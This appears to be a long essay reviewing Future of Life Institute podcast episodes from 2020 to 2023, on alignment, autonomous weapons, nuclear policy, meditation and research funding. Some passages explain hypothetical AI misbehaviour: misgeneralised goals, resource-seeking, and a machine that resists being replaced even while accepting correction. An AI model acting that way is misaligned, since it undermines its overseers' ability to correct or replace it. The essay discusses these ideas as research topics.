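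Inner alignment can fail even when the outer objective is correct. Suppose engineers train a program to find the door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The program may learn to look for doors or for red things. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, so the engineers see nothing wrong until they put the program in a building with white doors and red fire extinguishers. Shah and Shlegeris had described the same difficulty in people, whose behaviour also fits more than one set of goals.

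According to Play Podcasts, Hubinger and Perry evaluated three proposals in detail. They considered whether each would solve both alignment problems and whether it was competitive. A proposal is competitive in training if a developer can adopt it without falling far behind rivals, and competitive in performance if the finished system can do what rival systems do. Competitiveness matters because few companies would adopt a safe method if it meant losing their lead.

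Afterwards, Hubinger pointed readers to the transcript in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, and offered to answer questions. One reader thanked him and restated the inner alignment problem to check that he had understood it. People in the field were using the podcast to learn, and the discussion continued without FLI's involvement.

Hubinger and Shah left open who should choose the goals. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, discussed this on 3 September 2020 in the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*. The interview was about his paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which the journal *Minds and Machines* had accepted a week earlier. The paper distinguishes six things that people might want an AI to follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences,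 ideal preferences, interests and values.

A user's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests can conflict with one another and with moral values, even in a small case. Suppose a smoker tells a household assistant to order cigarettes. She intends it to buy her usual brand, and her past purchases show a revealed preference to keep smoking. If she were better informed and thought it over calmly, she might prefer to quit, which would also serve her interest in staying healthy. An assistant guided by moral values might also consider the children who breathe her smoke. A company that promises an AI aligned with its user has not said which of these the AI will follow.

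Gabriel argued that theorists need to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and do not need to discover the true moral principles. This makes alignment partly a political problem, and Play Podcasts lists democratic solutions among the interview's topics. Perry and Gabriel also spent over 20 minutes on the "long reflection", the idea that humanity should first make itself safe and then take a long time to work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

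These guests all accepted that alignment was a serious problem and argued mainly about how to solve it, though none came to promote an FLI campaign. Pinker, who thought much of the worry was misplaced, challenged FLI's premise more strongly.

### Pinker and Russell on superintelligence

On 15 June 2020, Perry released the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, a conversation he hosted between the two men. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had already publicly expressed scepticism about the danger of superintelligent AI. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the founder of CHAI, had co-written the standard textbook on AI and had recently published *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of powerful systems.

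Pinker and Russell mostly agreed for the first 70 minutes. Both thought intelligence was a kind of computation and doubted that deep learning alone would produce it. Russell said he smiled when people claimed that neural networks a thousand times larger would outthink humans. Pinker said nobody could train a system to cure cancer from examples, because there weren't 60 million other diseases with known cures to learn from. Russell mocked the idea that a machine should need billions or trillions of examples to learn to write an email asking for a job. That part of the discussion has aged badly, because chatbots trained on trillions of words now routinely write such emails.

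Perry then asked whether people would eventually build superintelligence and whether it would be an existential risk. He let Pinker answer first.

Pinker doubted that the concept of superintelligence made sense. He said that intelligence is not a single quantity that a squirrel has a little of and a person has more of, so nobody can simply extend the scale beyond humans. He thought a reader could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" in many discussions and the sentences would read the same.

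Pinker then argued that people who expect a clever machine to want to dominate humans, as humans dominated and often wiped out other animals, confuse intelligence with ambition. Humans have both because natural selection rewarded competition for mates and resources, but engineers have no reason to build ambition into a machine. David Hume had argued that reason can work out how to get what one wants but not what to want. Pinker also rejected the claim that a machine with any goal would have to protect itself to achieve it. His iPhone does not stop him from dropping it into a toilet, he said, and a bee dies when it stings. The bee shows that a creature can sacrifice itself for another goal. The iPhone is a weaker example because it makes no plans, and the claim is about machines that do.

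Pinker thought the debate more often concerned accidents, such as an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everyone into paperclips, or one that is told to cure cancer and gives people tumours so it can experiment on them. He called these stories self-refuting because they require designers foolish enough to give an untested system one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, and a supposedly intelligent system foolish enough to ignore every side effect. He added that even a car has brakes and a muffler. He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means.

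He also argued that worrying can do harm, and that fear had held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which he thought could have done great good. Some people who work on existential risk reason from expected value. If a disaster has probability *p* and would prevent *N* future lives, the expected loss is *p* × *N*, which can be enormous for any *p* above zero if *N* is large enough. Pinker said that the same reasoning would justify spending money to stop the evolution of killer gerbils, and that it could draw talented people away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

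Russell replied to the gerbil example that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. His concern was based on what companies were actually trying to build, so Pinker's objection to tiny probabilities did not apply to it.

Russell agreed that intelligence has no single scale, and said it doesn't need one. Chimpanzees beat humans at remembering strings of digits, but they don't have much of a chance against us. Machines already beat people at Go, where the whole board is visible, the rules are known and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves. Researchers can relax these restrictions until their methods work in a world with hidden facts, unknown rules and plans that take years. Russell expected this to happen by the end of the century, which he said was later than most experts predicted.

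Russell's main argument was that designers normally give an AI a fixed objective to maximize, and that they will always leave something out of it. If a machine is rewarded for a thousand things, it will give up any amount of something else for the smallest gain in any of them, because whatever was left out counts for nothing. His example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it as a human value because nobody has proposed changing it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Adding goals doesn't solve the problem, since several goals combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and the ranking can still be wrong. Even a machine without ambition would seek resources, because they help with almost any objective.

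Russell then conceded that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably see warnings first, and would then restrict further development or find a way to make it safe. But they could do that only if somebody pointed out how things might fail, as nuclear engineers do with reactor designs.

Pinker accepted that engineers should "test the living daylights" out of a system before letting it control anything. He thought the cancer and happiness stories were too far from ordinary engineering to be useful, especially when people called the danger existential. Russell answered that testing is less reliable than it sounds. Intel had tested the Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuitry. For a system more capable than its makers, the tests would have to cover everything it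 might do in the world and how the world would respond.

Russell proposed instead to build machines that know they are uncertain about what people want. He acknowledged that this would be difficult because people's preferences change, any powerful machine will influence them, and nobody knows which influences are acceptable. Shlegeris had raised another objection on the same podcast two months earlier. A machine might let its operators correct it because it is unsure of their wishes, but it could still resist being replaced by a machine that learns those wishes differently.

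Pinker's best reply, which came late, was that the features of the world that make an AI's failures hard to predict also make superintelligence hard to achieve. He said a machine can't foresee how billions of people will react, and it has to learn about physics through experiments that take time. He preferred to build tools for specific problems. Russell agreed that some imagined powers were physically impossible, but he said that systems far short of them could still do serious harm. He cited the computer scientist Danny Hillis's argument that the fossil fuel industry already behaves like an AI with a badly chosen objective, and has outwitted everyone else. Pinker offered a simpler explanation, that people like cheap energy and nobody had to pay for the damage.

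Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "intelligent". Russell used it to mean skill at achieving an objective, whatever the objective is. Pinker used the word in the same way when he argued that an intelligent machine need not seek power. But when he said that a superintelligent machine would not pursue one goal at everyone's expense, he was assuming that intelligence includes sensible goals. He can't easily hold both positions. If Hume was right, a machine can be extremely capable and still have a terrible objective.

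Pinker could still argue that competent people would not give such a machine power. In his closing statement, Russell recounted an exchange with Yann LeCun, Facebook's leading AI scientist, who had said that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell asked about Facebook's use of clicks to choose what people saw. LeCun replied that the company had dropped clicks years before because they were the wrong objective. Capable engineers had therefore made this mistake on a global scale. They also noticed and corrected it, as Pinker would have expected, but with a more powerful system they might not get the chance.

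### How Perry handled an opponent

Perry spoke three times in this 42-minute dispute, to ask the opening question, invite Russell to respond and request final statements. He did not interrupt or correct Pinker, and he gave him plenty of time. Russell spoke last and for longer because of the order in which Perry had called on them. The podcast gave a prominent critic a fair hearing on FLI's central subject, against a well-prepared defender.

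Perry's restraint also meant that he didn't challenge some points. Pinker regretted that "all these centers and smart people" were working on the existential risk of AI. FLI was one of the organisations he meant, or close to it, but Perry didn't answer on its behalf. He also didn't ask Russell why the public should treat the danger as urgent if Russell didn't find it very plausible. Raising either point would have tested the institute's position.

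The disclosure was also incomplete. Perry said he worked for FLI but did not tell listeners that the institute had a position on the question his guests were debating. Earlier, while arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons, Russell said a drone sold by a Turkish company was basically the one in *Slaughterbots*. Neither he nor Perry mentioned that FLI had made the film. Pinker did challenge the argument, replying that critics should compare such weapons with the artillery and bombing that had already killed millions.

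### Surveys, prizes and donations

Before the Pinker–Russell conversation began, Perry asked listeners to fill in a survey about the podcast and to nominate someone for the Future of Life Award, a $50,000 prize for people who had made the world much safer without receiving much recognition. FLI offered $3,000 to the first person to nominate the winner, $1,500 to whoever had invited the nominator, $750 to whoever had invited that person, and so on, halving each time so that the total could not exceed $6,000. FLI gave the 2020 award for the eradication of smallpox and made an episode about it, according to its *Future of Life Award 2020* page.

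In 2019, the notes to *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* ended with a link to a three-minute feedback survey. By April 2020, the Future of Life Institute was ending its episode notes with an appeal for donations, addressed to listeners who had found a conversation "meaningful or valuable". The notes to the Hubinger, Gabriel and Pinker–Russell episodes carried the same text, even though Pinker argued in his episode that society was devoting too much talent to the existential risk of AI.

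The appeal probably overstated how much the podcast depended on its audience. FLI received most of its funding from large gifts, and its accounts do not show how much listeners gave. The appeal also described a donation as direct support for the podcast, but the link led to FLI's general donation page.

### Music, Buddhism and the project of awakening

Outside the technical interviews, Perry's guests became more varied. In the episode before Pinker and Russell's, he discussed global priorities with Sam Harris, an American writer and podcaster known for his criticism of religion and interest in meditation. The physicist Sean Carroll discussed the history of human thought and how people should understand their place in the twenty-first century. Perry also hosted the electronic musician Sam Barker and David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, in an episode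 on art and "paradise engineering" that included a music mix.

Perry justified such episodes with an idea he credited to Tegmark and others, that humanity is in a race between the growing power of its technology and the wisdom with which it manages that technology. In the October 2020 episode *Stephen Batchelor on Awakening, Embracing Existential Risk, and Secular Buddhism*, he told listeners that he was pursuing the wisdom side of the race. Batchelor is a Buddhist teacher and former monk who rejects reincarnation and other traditional doctrines. Perry inserted long explanations of Buddhist terms into the recording, including one of non-duality, the view that the mind constructs the division between oneself and the rest of the world.

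Perry suggested to Batchelor that meditation could give people a lasting sense that things are fundamentally all right, so that pain need not become suffering. Batchelor was sceptical and called the idea that suffering is optional a cliché. He said that after 45 years of practice his consciousness seemed much the same at many levels, and that he had never met a teacher who was happy and at ease all the time. He thought greater compassion would probably make people feel more pain.

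Batchelor also criticised the habit of treating everything as a problem to solve. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he argued that the danger of technology lies in a way of thinking that separates people from nature and then treats nature as a resource. Perry objected that transhumanists would want to edit greed and hatred out of the human genome. Batchelor did not object to vaccines or therapy, but he believed that death and ageing were mysteries to live with and that no technique could produce wisdom or love.

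This was an awkward message for FLI, which exists to solve problems, and Perry applied it to effective altruism, the movement he said FLI belonged to. He described the movement as extremely focused on problem-solving and short of emotional connection with the people it helps. He hoped that if its members saw through the illusion of a separate self, they would stop favouring those close to them. Batchelor doubted that changing individual minds would be enough. He said the problems were built into social systems and that Buddhists had not yet produced an adequate theory of society. He was also pessimistic about what governments with four-year election cycles could do. Perry accepted the point about systems and closed by suggesting that wise people might work on systemic problems.

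### "Not an FLI Podcast"

On 9 February 2021 Perry released another conversation about awakening, with John Prendergast, a psychotherapist and meditation teacher who had taught at the California Institute of Integral Studies. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *John Prendergast on Non-dual Awareness and Wisdom for the 21st Century* describe it as "not an FLI Podcast" but a special release about a direction Perry considered important. He repeated the disclaimer aloud and called the episode more personal.

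Over nearly two hours, Prendergast led meditations for letting go of thoughts, moving attention from the head to the heart, and examining deep beliefs. Perry took part, and when he worked on his belief that the universe is dangerous, he described feeling a "loving embrace" and then fear of being hurt. At the end he said he felt as though he had received a private session.

Perry tried in his introduction to connect meditation to FLI's work. He argued that if engineers align AI with the values people have now, the machines will amplify the confusion and greed that create existential risks. He concluded that engineers need to understand how people's values improve, which people can observe in themselves through meditation. He described this as a need to "debug ourselves in order to debug AI", but allowed that technical and political measures might be enough.

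The first part of this argument deserves attention, because a system that copies people's values will copy their faults too. The step from there to meditation is much weaker. Perry wanted AI to develop towards "what is true and good", and he assumed that awakening reveals what that is. Gabriel had argued on the podcast five months earlier that people with different beliefs need principles they can all accept, and many of them would not accept Perry's. Prendergast said that he knew little about AI and that it was hard to identify a direct relationship between awakening and existential risk. He also doubted that a machine could have the heart's wisdom, but Perry disagreed.

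FLI had long told readers that its guests' views were not necessarily its own. The Prendergast disclaimer went further by separating the institute from a whole episode, including the host's reasons for making it. Whoever wrote it must have assumed that listeners would normally take a programme on FLI's feed to represent the institute, even when Perry was only pursuing a personal interest.

In practice, there was little separation between the episode and FLI. FLI hosted it on its own website and sent it to the same subscribers. According to Play Podcasts, the episode notes included the usual request to donate to FLI, a few lines below the statement that this was not an FLI podcast. Prendergast spoke as though he were on the institute's programme, at one point linking its name to the fear that the world is dangerous.

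An episode's subject did not determine how FLI labelled it. Batchelor had also discussed awakening and non-duality, and FLI released that interview as an ordinary episode. The most relevant difference is that Batchelor argued about these ideas, while Prendergast taught them as a practice and Perry took part. That may explain the label, although neither Perry nor FLI gave this reason. In June 2021 the podcast returned to wisdom in an episode released under FLI's name, in which the investor Nicolas Berggruen discussed what wisdom consists of and how to live an examined life, according to Play Podcasts.

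Perry also made episodes about AI policy and weapons in these years, and his last interview was in March 2022. Neither he nor FLI appears to have explained publicly why he left. He seems to have pursued his interest in awakening elsewhere. In *Episode 57* of his own podcast, which is undated, Spira interviewed a Lucas Perry of *The Mu Podcast*, presumably the same man, about stages of awakening and whether non-dual ideas could guide the creation of AI.

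## Early policy episodes on AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear arms, 2020–2021

Perry made several episodes about what governments should do, alongside his interviews on alignment, ethics and meditation. He had discussed Chinese AI strategy with Jeffrey Ding in 2019. An episode dated 18 February 2020, still under the AI Alignment Podcast name, covered the more practical question of how people who worry about superintelligence can influence policy themselves.

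### Moës and Brown on acting early

Perry's guests on the Future of Life Institute's *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020) were Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown. Moës represented The Future Society, a civil society group concerned with AI governance, in Brussels. Perry told listeners that Brown was FLI's senior adviser for government affairs and that his job was to reduce catastrophic risks by influencing policymaking in the United States.

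Their argument relied on path dependency, the tendency of early decisions to limit later ones. Moës expected the EU's first AI law to set the limits within which later laws could develop. Brown said that governments usually return to a subject only every five or ten years, so someone who arrives three years late with a brilliant idea may find that the law has already passed. Legislators also copy old texts. Moës thought that if an early law required systems to be robust and corrigible (open to correction by people), legislators might paste those words into a new law ten or fifteen years later, even if nobody who cared about them still had any influence. Brown called laws that keep working as the technology changes "evergreen".

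Moës also argued that officials listen to people who have spent ten or twenty years on a subject and tend to dismiss someone who wants to talk only about AGI. He therefore wanted people who feared AGI to start working on current problems, so that they would have the experience and contacts when more powerful systems arrived.

He acknowledged that it was still too early to raise AGI in most Brussels meetings. Policymakers saw AI mainly as an opportunity, and he thought they would react badly to a pessimistic opening. This makes the strategy a little awkward, because advisers motivated by one danger would earn trust by working on others. It need not be dishonest, since a rule that makes systems more robust is useful for both. But Perry could have asked whether officials ought to know what their advisers were ultimately worried about. Perry came close when he remarked that most of the benefits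 for AGI risk seemed to be indirect.

The harder objection is that if early laws are difficult to change, so are early mistakes. Brown himself said that some technology laws become outdated or even harmful because lawmakers wrote them for the problems of their day. Nobody asked how people in 2020 could know which rules would suit machines that did not yet exist. Moës did mention that some members of the EU's expert group on AI preferred self-regulation, because they thought society would notice problems and deal with them as they arose, but he disagreed and nobody else presented their view.

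Moës's predictions have held up fairly well. The European Commission published its white paper on AI the day after the episode came out. He expected a law within about five years, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. FLI's success in getting general-purpose systems into the act is the sort of influence he had described, although the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations probably did as much to persuade legislators.

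Perry also asked whether countries can rationally avoid a race to build AGI. In the simple model, each of two rivals does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be safer if neither raced. Brown replied that the result depends on how much risk each side sees in an AI that people can't control. If both sides expect disaster, winning is worth little, so better information could change their behaviour. Moës thought an institution could also change the result by making both sides' promises enforceable, and he gave nuclear treaties as imperfect examples. He said every country gains from sharing safety research, but he expected countries to keep competing over raw capability. He named FLI and his own organisation among the groups that could help stop such races.

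Perry began the episode by summarising five of Moës's points for listeners to reflect on and asking for donations. At the end, Moës asked listeners who shared his concerns to contact him, since so few people were doing this work. The episode made a reasoned case for joining FLI's line of work, and FLI disclosed its interest, but the case was largely untested.

### Scharre on the case for and against a ban

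Four weeks later Perry interviewed Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). Scharre had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan and had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The institute described the episode as covering the potential benefits and risks of such weapons. Scharre had also appeared on another of its episodes about autonomous weapons, listed by Play Podcasts, speaking for the first 37 minutes before five other guests.

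Perry introduced the 2020 interview by asking how the world will deal with subtler problems if it can't agree that AI should not make the decision to kill. The question presupposes that AI should not make that decision, which was the point in dispute. He thanked his colleague Emilia Javorsky, who by the following year was leading FLI's advocacy on autonomous weapons, for help with the questions.

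Scharre began by distinguishing three kinds of weapon that people often confuse. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target, though the missile may guide itself there. A supervised weapon chooses and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can intervene. At least 30 countries use supervised weapons, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. A fully autonomous weapon searches an area for some time and attacks what it finds, and no one can intervene. A few exist, such as Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, but Scharre said they were not widely used.

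He then set out the case against a ban. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, so a new treaty might only repeat that prohibition. Those laws cover the effects of an attack but not who or what should pick the target. If a machine someday makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Treaties that define a weapon by its technology can also become outdated. By Scharre's account, early bans on poison gas covered gas fired in artillery shells, so in the First World War the Germans first released it from canisters on the ground.

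Scharre gave the case against autonomous weapons at least as much time. Militaries could lawfully lay landmines if they marked and recorded the minefields, but many scattered mines from the air. Campaigners concluded that governments would not use mines responsibly and pressed for a complete ban, and the same could happen with autonomous weapons. Security forces have sometimes refused a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, and machines would not refuse. Scharre also worried about accidents. Car companies can test on real roads, but militaries cannot test a weapon in the next war, where an enemy will be trying to fool it.

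Perry said people had to take part in decisions to kill because no machine could yet learn everything people value, and he suggested that soldiers' suffering might be necessary to make societies tire of war. Scharre answered that he often heard this from philosophers and rarely from people who had been in combat. He said that insisting that a human make the decision also means choosing post-traumatic stress and guilt for a small number of young people. He thought one could still defend that choice, as long as one admitted the harm. When Perry asked whether veterans' experience of war makes them less willing to support another one, Scharre said he didn't know.

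Scharre also criticised FLI's own campaign on the podcast. He quoted the institute's open letter, which predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and said the phrase contained many unexplained assumptions. He doubted that there was an arms race, because he struggled to name any military programme clearly meant to build a fully autonomous weapon. He also disagreed with Stuart Russell about *Slaughterbots*, the film in which tiny drones hunt people down. He accepted that engineers could build such drones with existing technology, but thought Russell underestimated how well governments could defend against them and stop them from spreading.

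Perry challenged Scharre here more firmly than he did most guests. He said that weapons with some autonomy already existed, so it was odd to call them hypothetical, and that any military that could gain such an advantage would surely pursue it. Scharre replied that commanders also want weapons that do what they intend and that an enemy can't hack, which gives them a reason to keep people in control. He added that military budgets still went mostly to traditional, crewed equipment. Militaries' plans have changed since 2020, so his point about budgets is weaker evidence about later years, but his point about incentives still applies.

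Scharre partly agreed with FLI on Perry's opening question. He said the stakes were "certainly not existential" unless machines controlled nuclear launches, but that agreeing on some limits would be good practice for governments, scientists and campaigners who might later have to cooperate on more dangerous AI. His argument supports negotiations but not FLI's preferred result, because it places more importance on the habit of making rules than on the exact rules.

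### Russell, Kallenborn and the campaign website

FLI released its next long episode on the subject, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, on 25 February 2021. Perry said at the start that the release was timed to coincide with the launch of FLI's website autonomousweapons.org. Javorsky, who introduced herself as the leader of FLI's advocacy on the issue, then compared the decision on autonomous weapons to the ban on biological weapons, which she credited with protecting the reputation of biotechnology. She said "we are completely toast" if the world couldn't agree that AI shouldn't kill people on the basis of sensor data.

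Russell's central argument was that autonomous weapons can kill on a large scale because the need for human operators no longer limits how many an attacker can use at once. Someone who can afford a thousand times as many drones can then kill roughly a thousand times as many people, so cheap drones become a weapon of mass destruction. He said that he and three good graduate students could, within a term, build a device that would enter the UN building, find the Russian ambassador and deliver a package to him. He did not claim that anyone had shown a swarm of 10,000 drones fighting as a unit, but he thought a well-funded government project could produce one in under two years.

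Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, had argued in print that armed swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He added that drones in a swarm share information, so one drone's mistake can spread to all the others. Errors also add up when they don't spread. If 10,000 drones each make one decision with a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the wrong target, the swarm attacks about ten wrong targets. Since nobody can supervise thousands of drones, larger swarms push militaries towards full autonomy.

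The guests discussed objections to a ban, at times in more practical terms than anything in Scharre's interview. Russell accepted that many people see a moral duty to build weapons that would spare civilians, and he expected accuracy to improve. But he argued that weapons that spare civilians and weapons that don't can use the same technology, so buyers who want to kill civilians will have it too. This is a good reply to the claim that such weapons make war more humane, but it depends on a treaty keeping them from those buyers.

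Perry questioned that assumption, asking why a treaty would work when the software and parts are so easy to obtain that he could imagine building one of these weapons in his garage. Russell answered that he wasn't worried about a single weapon. Terrorists have made small amounts of chemical weapons, but governments monitor the companies that sell the ingredients, which makes a large arsenal much harder to assemble. He said controls on drone manufacturers could have the same effect, though he expected small terrorist attacks to get worse regardless.

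Russell also conceded that verification was a serious problem. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. With autonomous weapons, a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one overnight. He therefore proposed physically separating a drone's computer from its firing circuit, so that only a remote signal could fire the weapon, and limiting the number of drones per control station. He pointed out that a government could still replace the person at the control station with another machine. Kallenborn was more hopeful, because a swarm attack would leave wreckage for investigators to examine.

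Since the United States and Russia opposed a complete ban, Russell suggested that a ban on small anti-personnel weapons might achieve more. He cited as a precedent a nineteenth-century agreement that outlawed explosive projectiles under 400 grams but did not restrict artillery. Russell was a leading advocate of a ban, and he made this concession on the day FLI launched its campaign site.

Kallenborn rejected campaigners' common argument that countries will start wars more readily if only machines are at risk. He cited research suggesting that states with drones had been fairly careful with them. Russell agreed that the campaigners' argument was too simple.

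The discussion, however, left out some of Scharre's objections. Neither guest discussed whether the laws of war already cover the problem. Javorsky said that a global AI arms race was under way, eleven months after Scharre had told Perry that he saw none, and Perry did not mention the disagreement. Kallenborn did bring up a written exchange between Scharre and Russell, but said only that he had found the counterarguments unconvincing, without explaining them.

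On the show, Russell repeated the comparison between autonomous drones and Kalashnikovs. *Debating Slaughterbots*, a reply to Russell and his colleagues in IEEE Spectrum, argues that the rifle is a poor comparison because there is almost no effort to control it and Americans can buy semi-automatic versions legally. It suggests rocket launchers and anti-aircraft missiles instead, since governments keep them from the general public. This is close to Russell's point about chemical weapons. Both sides thought governments could restrict supply, but they disagreed about whether governments could do so while keeping such drones for their own armies, or whether factories would have to stop making them.

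Russell was also close to the campaign. Crowder (2017) had called him the prime mover behind *Slaughterbots* when introducing an interview with him in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he published an article in *IEEE Spectrum* four months after the podcast with Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark, all of FLI. The article's title was a statement that the weapons already existed and must be banned. On the podcast, Perry introduced him as a Berkeley professor and UN adviser and did not mention the film that he and the institute had made.

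At the end of the interview, Kallenborn said that governments rarely ban a weapon before somebody has used it widely. He saw fear as the remedy and praised *Slaughterbots* for producing it. Perry agreed that fear was needed and compared the problem with the world's poor preparation for COVID-19. Fear can make people look more closely at a danger, as Kallenborn argued, but it doesn't help them decide whether a ban or export controls would work better. The two interviews together give listeners much of what they need to judge that, but anyone who found only the second, through the campaign site, would have heard a partial version.

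### Fihn on deterrence

On 22 January 2021 the treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force, and FLI released the Future of Life Institute's *Beatrice Fihn on the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) the same day. Fihn had discussed the treaty with Conn before the negotiations began. Since then her campaign, ICAN, had won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. (She returned to FLI in 2026 for the *ProHuman* series.)

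In a philosophical introduction, Perry suggested that people give nuclear weapons much of their political power by believing in it, as a bullied person may give the bully power by accepting the role of victim. Fihn's campaign also aims to strip the weapons of prestige, so he was inviting listeners to share one of its premises before she spoke. The comparison has limits, because nuclear weapons can destroy a city whether or not its people feel threatened.

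Perry presented the case for deterrence, saying that nuclear weapons let a small country defend itself against a much larger one and that North Korea understandably wanted them after the American bombing during the Korean War. Fihn replied that nuclear weapons make a country a target. If they really prevented war, she asked, why would anyone object to every country having them? She thought North Korea would probably not be facing invasion plans if it had no nuclear weapons. That is doubtful, since the hostility began decades before North Korea had them, but Perry set aside the debate about total elimination for the moment.

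Fihn repeated her 2017 argument that somebody will eventually use the weapons if governments keep them forever, because the risk is always greater than zero. This is true if the yearly risk stays the same. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one use in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent. Her argument is therefore a reason not to keep the present arrangements forever, but it does not by itself show that elimination is the only way out, since measures that keep cutting the risk would also help.

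Perry favoured such measures. He suggested that the United States could keep perhaps 600 weapons on submarines and bombers, scrap its land-based missiles, take the rest off hair-trigger alert and promise never to use them first. He couldn't see how this would weaken deterrence. Fihn explained why governments resist these measures. If the president needed someone else's approval to launch, an enemy would know that a response might come late. If a country promised never to strike first, a rival could push much harder with conventional forces. She agreed with Perry's proposals but thought governments would keep refusing them as long as they believed the weapons protected them, so she wanted to attack that belief directly.

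When Perry asked Fihn to present the military's arguments, she said, "they don't really make a lot of sense to me." She still mentioned that the United States might want to answer a chemical or biological attack, and that allies such as Japan and Poland had objected when the Obama administration considered a no-first-use promise. This was useful information, and Perry's request for it was an improvement on 2017, when nobody had responded to similar claims. But a defender of deterrence could have answered her other point from 2017, about having to mean the threat, by saying that even a small chance of retaliation deters an attack when the damage would be so large. Nobody made that reply because Fihn was the only guest.

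The interview's last listed topic was how to get involved, and the Future of Life Institute again used the notes to ask for donations.

### FLI's staff, and Abdalla on research money

In another episode that January, FLI's own team were the guests, looking back on 2020 and discussing the institute's engagement with governments. In March the institute advertised policy jobs in its episode notes. These jobs required more agreement with FLI's views than the podcast producer job advertised in July, because someone who disagrees with FLI will find it hard to persuade legislators on its behalf. The notices also fit Moës and Brown's argument, made a year earlier, that the cause was short of people with policy experience.

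In November 2020, Perry had interviewed Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, about how corporate funding can influence academic research, a problem that bears on all these episodes. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which Abdalla wrote with Moustafa Abdalla, compares the way large technology companies fund universities with the way tobacco companies did. In the 1950s, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies set up a research body and paid scientists through it. The Abdallas argue that this kind of funding can help a company improve its public image, influence universities' events and decisions, shape which questions scientists study, and find academics whose views already suit it.

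A company can influence policy advice without bribing anyone or altering a result. Suppose two researchers work on biased algorithms. One looks for technical corrections, and the other asks whether companies should sell the systems at all. If a company funds only the first, that researcher can hire students, publish more and seem like the obvious person for a government to consult. Both researchers may be entirely honest, but the advice still favours the company.

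The comparison with tobacco is harsh in one respect. Technology companies also pay computer scientists because the companies need their discoveries and want to hire their students, so a large number of funded academics doesn't prove that the companies are trying to control the debate. But the selection effect doesn't require bad intentions, so it can also apply to a charity.

Like the companies, FLI influenced which questions academics worked on, in its case by making AI safety the subject of its 2015 grants. The money came from Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was developing AI for cars. FLI also interviews researchers and seeks to influence legislation, so it can fund a scientist, interview them for its audience and then cite them to a government. It now refuses money from large technology companies, which protects it from their influence but doesn't limit its own influence on the people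 it pays.

Unlike Google or Microsoft, FLI sells nothing that its grantees might find harmful. It also has far less money, so few departments could depend on it, and scientists who doubt its position can easily find other support. But it has an interest in being right about the danger of AI and in being believed, which could still lead it to prefer researchers who find the danger serious. Abdalla's argument therefore applies to FLI in a weaker form.

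The Abdallas urged universities to debate whether to accept company money and on what conditions. The podcast could take the simpler step of telling listeners whether a guest had received an FLI grant, as briefly as Perry told them that Brown worked for FLI.

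## Gus Docker's first years and the 2023 pause letter

Docker published on a regular schedule, which Perry had never done. From 6 October 2022 to 11 May 2023 the podcast came out on 32 Thursdays in a row, and most of those episodes ran for less than an hour. He kept up this pace partly by splitting long conversations into several episodes. Ajeya Cotra, the philosopher Anders Sandberg and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, each supplied three episodes. So did Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, early in 2023. Later, episodes came out less often and ran longer. In 2024 there were 24, and 20 of them lasted over an hour.

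The written notes became shorter at the same time. For Perry's last interview, with the Amodeis, the Future of Life Institute had published a list of topics, 34 timestamps, a feedback survey and an appeal for donations. Docker's notes usually consisted of a sentence or two about the guest, a link to the guest's work and the timestamps. A typical episode no longer included an appeal for donations, and at most invited listeners to read more or, between December 2022 and June 2023, to follow the institute on social media.

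Docker's first guests talked about nuclear winter, aliens, venture capital and poker as well as AI. From the spring of 2023 most guests talked about AI, though he still interviewed Carl Robichaud and Annie Jacobsen about nuclear war and Johannes Ackva about climate change.

Docker begins interviews plainly, as when he asked Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who writes about AI risk, to introduce himself. He also likes to put objections to his guests, and often gave them a separate chapter of the episode. In May 2023 he began an episode with 15 minutes on objections to AI safety, which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control advanced AI, answered. A month later Carlsmith sorted scepticism about AI risk into types, and in August Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance, answered objections to governance. The objections in these months nearly always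 came from people who had already rejected them.

### The letter and its critics

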